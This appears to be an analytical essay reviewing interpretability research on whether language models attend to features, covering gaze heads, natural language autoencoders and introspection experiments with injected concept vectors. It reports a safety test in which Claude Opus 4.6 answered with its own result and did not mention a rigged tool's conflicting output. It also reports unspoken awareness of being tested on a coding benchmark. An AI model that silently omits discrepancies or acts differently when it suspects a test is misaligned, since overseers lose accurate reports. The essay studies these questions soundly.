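Some questions had several right answers, such as the letters in all the panels with hearts. When the researchers hid the next matching panel from the text positions at every layer of the language model, the model skipped to the one after it in 84.8% of cases. When they hid it only from layer 25 onwards, the model did so in 2.8% of cases, because it had already selected a panel by then. One would expect these results if the matching panels compete to be selected.

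The study also shows that most of the right heads had been identified from attention maps, along with many that mattered less for this task. Gandikota and colleagues selected 32 gaze heads by their effect on the answer, and 23 of these were among the 100 that the earlier study had identified from maps. Transferring the queries of the 32 changed the answer as predicted in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for the earlier 100. Some of the other heads may matter elsewhere, however, because reading a letter is a narrower task than describing a comic.

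When the researchers blocked the gaze heads from the picture, 88.2% of the answers remained correct, because information about the letter also entered at positions between the word for the shape and the answer. When they blocked both routes, only 2.6% remained correct. Someone who blocked only the gaze heads might wrongly conclude that the model did not use them.

These results are good evidence that a model can select part of a picture because of a feature and use that selection to respond in a task. Such selection meets Wayne Wu's condition for attention if the model counts as a subject. But the question includes the name of the shape, so this is not a case of attending to something without being able to report it.

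The same design could test claim (2) for the five-legged dog. Suppose the dog also has three spots, and researchers ask the same model about its legs in one run and its spots in another. If the model attends to the number of legs, adding a fifth leg should raise the probability of "five" more when the question is about legs than when it is about spots. This could happen even if the model still answered "four". The researchers could then transfer the request from one run to the other and see whether the effect moved with it.

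### Turning activity into sentences

All these experiments require a researcher to decide in advance which feature to test. A *natural language autoencoder* does not, because it describes a model's activity in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the decoder, receives a single residual-stream vector h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor R, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training makes the squared distance between the two vectors as small as possible:

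‖h − R(z)‖².

Always guessing the average vector would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was 20% to 40% of the error from guessing the average. Training therefore rewards descriptions from which the vector can be rebuilt, whether or not they are true.

In one safety test, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

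Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inferred from the decoder's descriptions that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then attended to that result instead of the tool's. The descriptions mentioned deception and an incorrect answer only at the position where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point, not that it had planned to deceive.

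The decoder's output is weak evidence of what the model attended to, because attention connects one position to others and the decoder receives the activity at only one position. If that activity includes the number 491, the decoder can only infer where the number came from.

The researchers therefore checked the explanation with an attribution graph, which estimates how strongly representations inside a model affect a particular output. A representation of numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool, which confirmed the early calculation. The graph also showed that the model drew on both results when it answered, though more strongly on its own, so the claim that it had attended only to its own result needed correcting.

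That correction matters because it shows that 492 competed and lost. But an attribution graph only estimates effects, so the three tests could establish this more firmly. Researchers could make the problem too hard for the model to solve without the tool and see whether it then gave the tool's result. They could leave the transcript unchanged and ask the model what the tool had returned. They could also replace the model's stored 491 with 493 and see whether it answered "493".

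So far, the case supports the claim that the model attended to its own result, which it reported. The unreported 492 had some influence but not priority, so it does not meet the condition in (3′).

### Details that the decoder invents

Descriptions can include things that were not in the text. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description of a short rhyme quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the input.

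False details in a description are usually related to the passage's subject. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. An error like this can survive training because the wrong chronicle still points to Korean history, which helps the reconstructor. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, the reconstruction suffered most if the claim was true, less if it was false but relevant, and least if it was unrelated. These differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

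The first stage of training may contribute too. The decoder learns from summaries by another Claude model, which was told to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text. The decoder therefore starts by imitating plausible guesses about a model's thoughts.

General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at neighbouring positions are more reliable than those that don't. But the researchers established this for claims about the input, which anyone can check, unlike a claim that the model "suspects" something.

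Researchers can check a decoder's descriptions indirectly by changing the situation and seeing whether the descriptions change. According to Anthropic, the descriptions suggested that Claude knew it was being tested on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making tests more realistic tended to lower the rate, and strengthening the model's representation of being tested raised it, even when the model never mentioned a test. This is good evidence that the decoder detects something real that the model does not report, but it does not show that the model prioritized the possibility of a test over anything else.

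An independent audit suggests that decoders are particularly weak at showing which of several influences prevailed. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood asked two smaller models survey questions with and without pressure, such as a user stating an opinion. Sood then tested whether a simple classifier could recover three facts from the words in the decoders' descriptions, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 a perfect score.

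| Fact to recover | Score |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | At least 0.98 |
| The answer that the pressure favoured | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.58 to 0.60 |

In one case, a probe of the same activity scored 0.765 on the last question, while the descriptions scored 0.577. The activity therefore contained some information that was missing from the descriptions or that the classifier could not find in them. Sood also added a sentence to each description saying whether the pressure had worked. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one, so training probably did not reward the decoder for including this information.

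The larger decoders at Anthropic may do better. But a description that mentions both the user's opinion and the model's answer does not show that one caused the other. Similarly, a description that mentioned both 491 and 492 would not show which one the model attended to.

### Features without a name

Some features may be impossible to describe in words. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, propose looking for *xeno-representations*, which stand for distinctions that a model uses but people have no adequate concept for. They distinguish *designating* a representation from *interpreting* it. Researchers could locate a direction in a model's activity, find the inputs that activate it and measure what happens when they change it, without being able to say what it stands for.

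Part of their argument is mathematical. If a property is any set of a system's possible states, a system with N states has 2ᴺ properties. Ten on-off units have 1,024 states and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. If a system has infinitely many states, it has more properties than there are finite descriptions.

Most possible properties will never have a short description, but almost all of them are arbitrary collections of states that no system has any use for. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and regard it as an empirical question whether trained models use any distinctions beyond human concepts. They also point out that most methods begin with a human label, so the familiar results of interpretability research may partly reflect where researchers have looked.

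The network that identified sex from photographs of the retina is a milder case, because people could describe the likely cues once researchers had found them, though no report from the network could have named them before then.

The tests for attending can also be run on a direction that has no name. Researchers could collect inputs that activate the direction strongly or weakly and check whether its influence depends on the task and on competing features. But claim (2) is that the system attended to a feature of its *input*, and an unnamed direction might instead represent the model's uncertainty or a step in its own calculation. To rule that out, researchers would have to find what the inputs that activate the direction have in common, which comes close to naming it. If the model failed to report such a feature, that would be little evidence that it hadn't perceived it, because the model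 would have no word for it. The Jacobian lens would probably miss the feature for the same reason.

### Asking the model afterwards

A model's account of what it attended to is evidence only if the account depends on what happened inside the model. To test whether such accounts ever do, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calculated vectors for concepts such as bread in much the same way as Gurnee and colleagues, then added them to a model's activity, so that the content of the added state was known in advance. Lindsey told the model that this might happen and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

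Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. To succeed, it had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, and then identify the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections did not make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so they had not simply given it a tendency to agree.

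In signal detection terms, this looks like a very cautious observer. The formulas do not work with a false alarm rate of zero, so psychologists often count half a false alarm, which here gives a rate of 0.5%. With a hit rate of 20%, sensitivity and criterion are both about 1.7. These numbers are rough, because a hit also required the model to name the concept. If every failure had been a denial, and half of all trials had contained an injection, a "no" would have lowered the chance of an injection only from 50% to 44%, so the model's denials would be almost no evidence that nothing was there.

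In another experiment, Lindsey made a model appear to have said "bread" for no reason and then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for bread into the model's activity before the word, the model was more likely to say it had meant it, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the vector afterwards did not have this effect. So the model's later account depended partly on an earlier internal state, but Lindsey had planted that state, and the reason the model gave was false.

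Lindsey also told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. The representation of the word was stronger when they were told to think about it. This resembles a task test, because the model wrote the same sentence both times. But the word had nothing to do with copying the sentence, so the experiment shows that instructions can strengthen a representation but not that the model selected the word to guide its response.

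Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argued in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) that noticing an injection does not establish introspection. They also require that the model's account depend on internal states in a way the input alone could not explain, and that it come from a representation *about* another internal state. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector was unusually long, and it would often be right without representing its own states as such.

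Injection meets the first condition, but Singh and colleagues suspected that models were only noticing that something was unusual. They added trials in which nothing was injected but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain word. When Gemma-3-27B had to report either an injection or nothing, it claimed an injection on 10.9% of trials that had one, 48.5% of trials with the odd prompt, and none of the ordinary trials.

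Other trials included a third answer option, that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B with one version of the instructions.

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Odd prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the model cannot reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. That is fair, since the model labeled injections as prompt manipulations almost as often as it labeled them correctly. But its answers were not random, because it reported an injection more than twice as often after a real injection as after an odd prompt.

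The results may not apply to Claude, which Singh and colleagues could not test because only Anthropic has access to its activity. In their main experiments, Llama-3.1-70B did best with injections at layer 2 of 80, while Claude Opus 4.1 did best with them about two thirds of the way through. An injection so close to the input may act much like a change to the words, and so be harder to distinguish from one. The objection to the original experiment still applies, because noticing that something was unusual would have been enough to succeed.

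Neither study asked models what they had *attended* to. Researchers could redirect a model's gaze heads while keeping the picture and the question the same, then ask which panel it had looked at. Gandikota and Bau came close when they switched the gaze heads to a new panel every 50 tokens. The model described the panels in the order they imposed, but in the example they show, it kept numbering its descriptions 1, 2, 3. It may have been numbering a list, so researchers would have to ask it directly which panel it had looked at.
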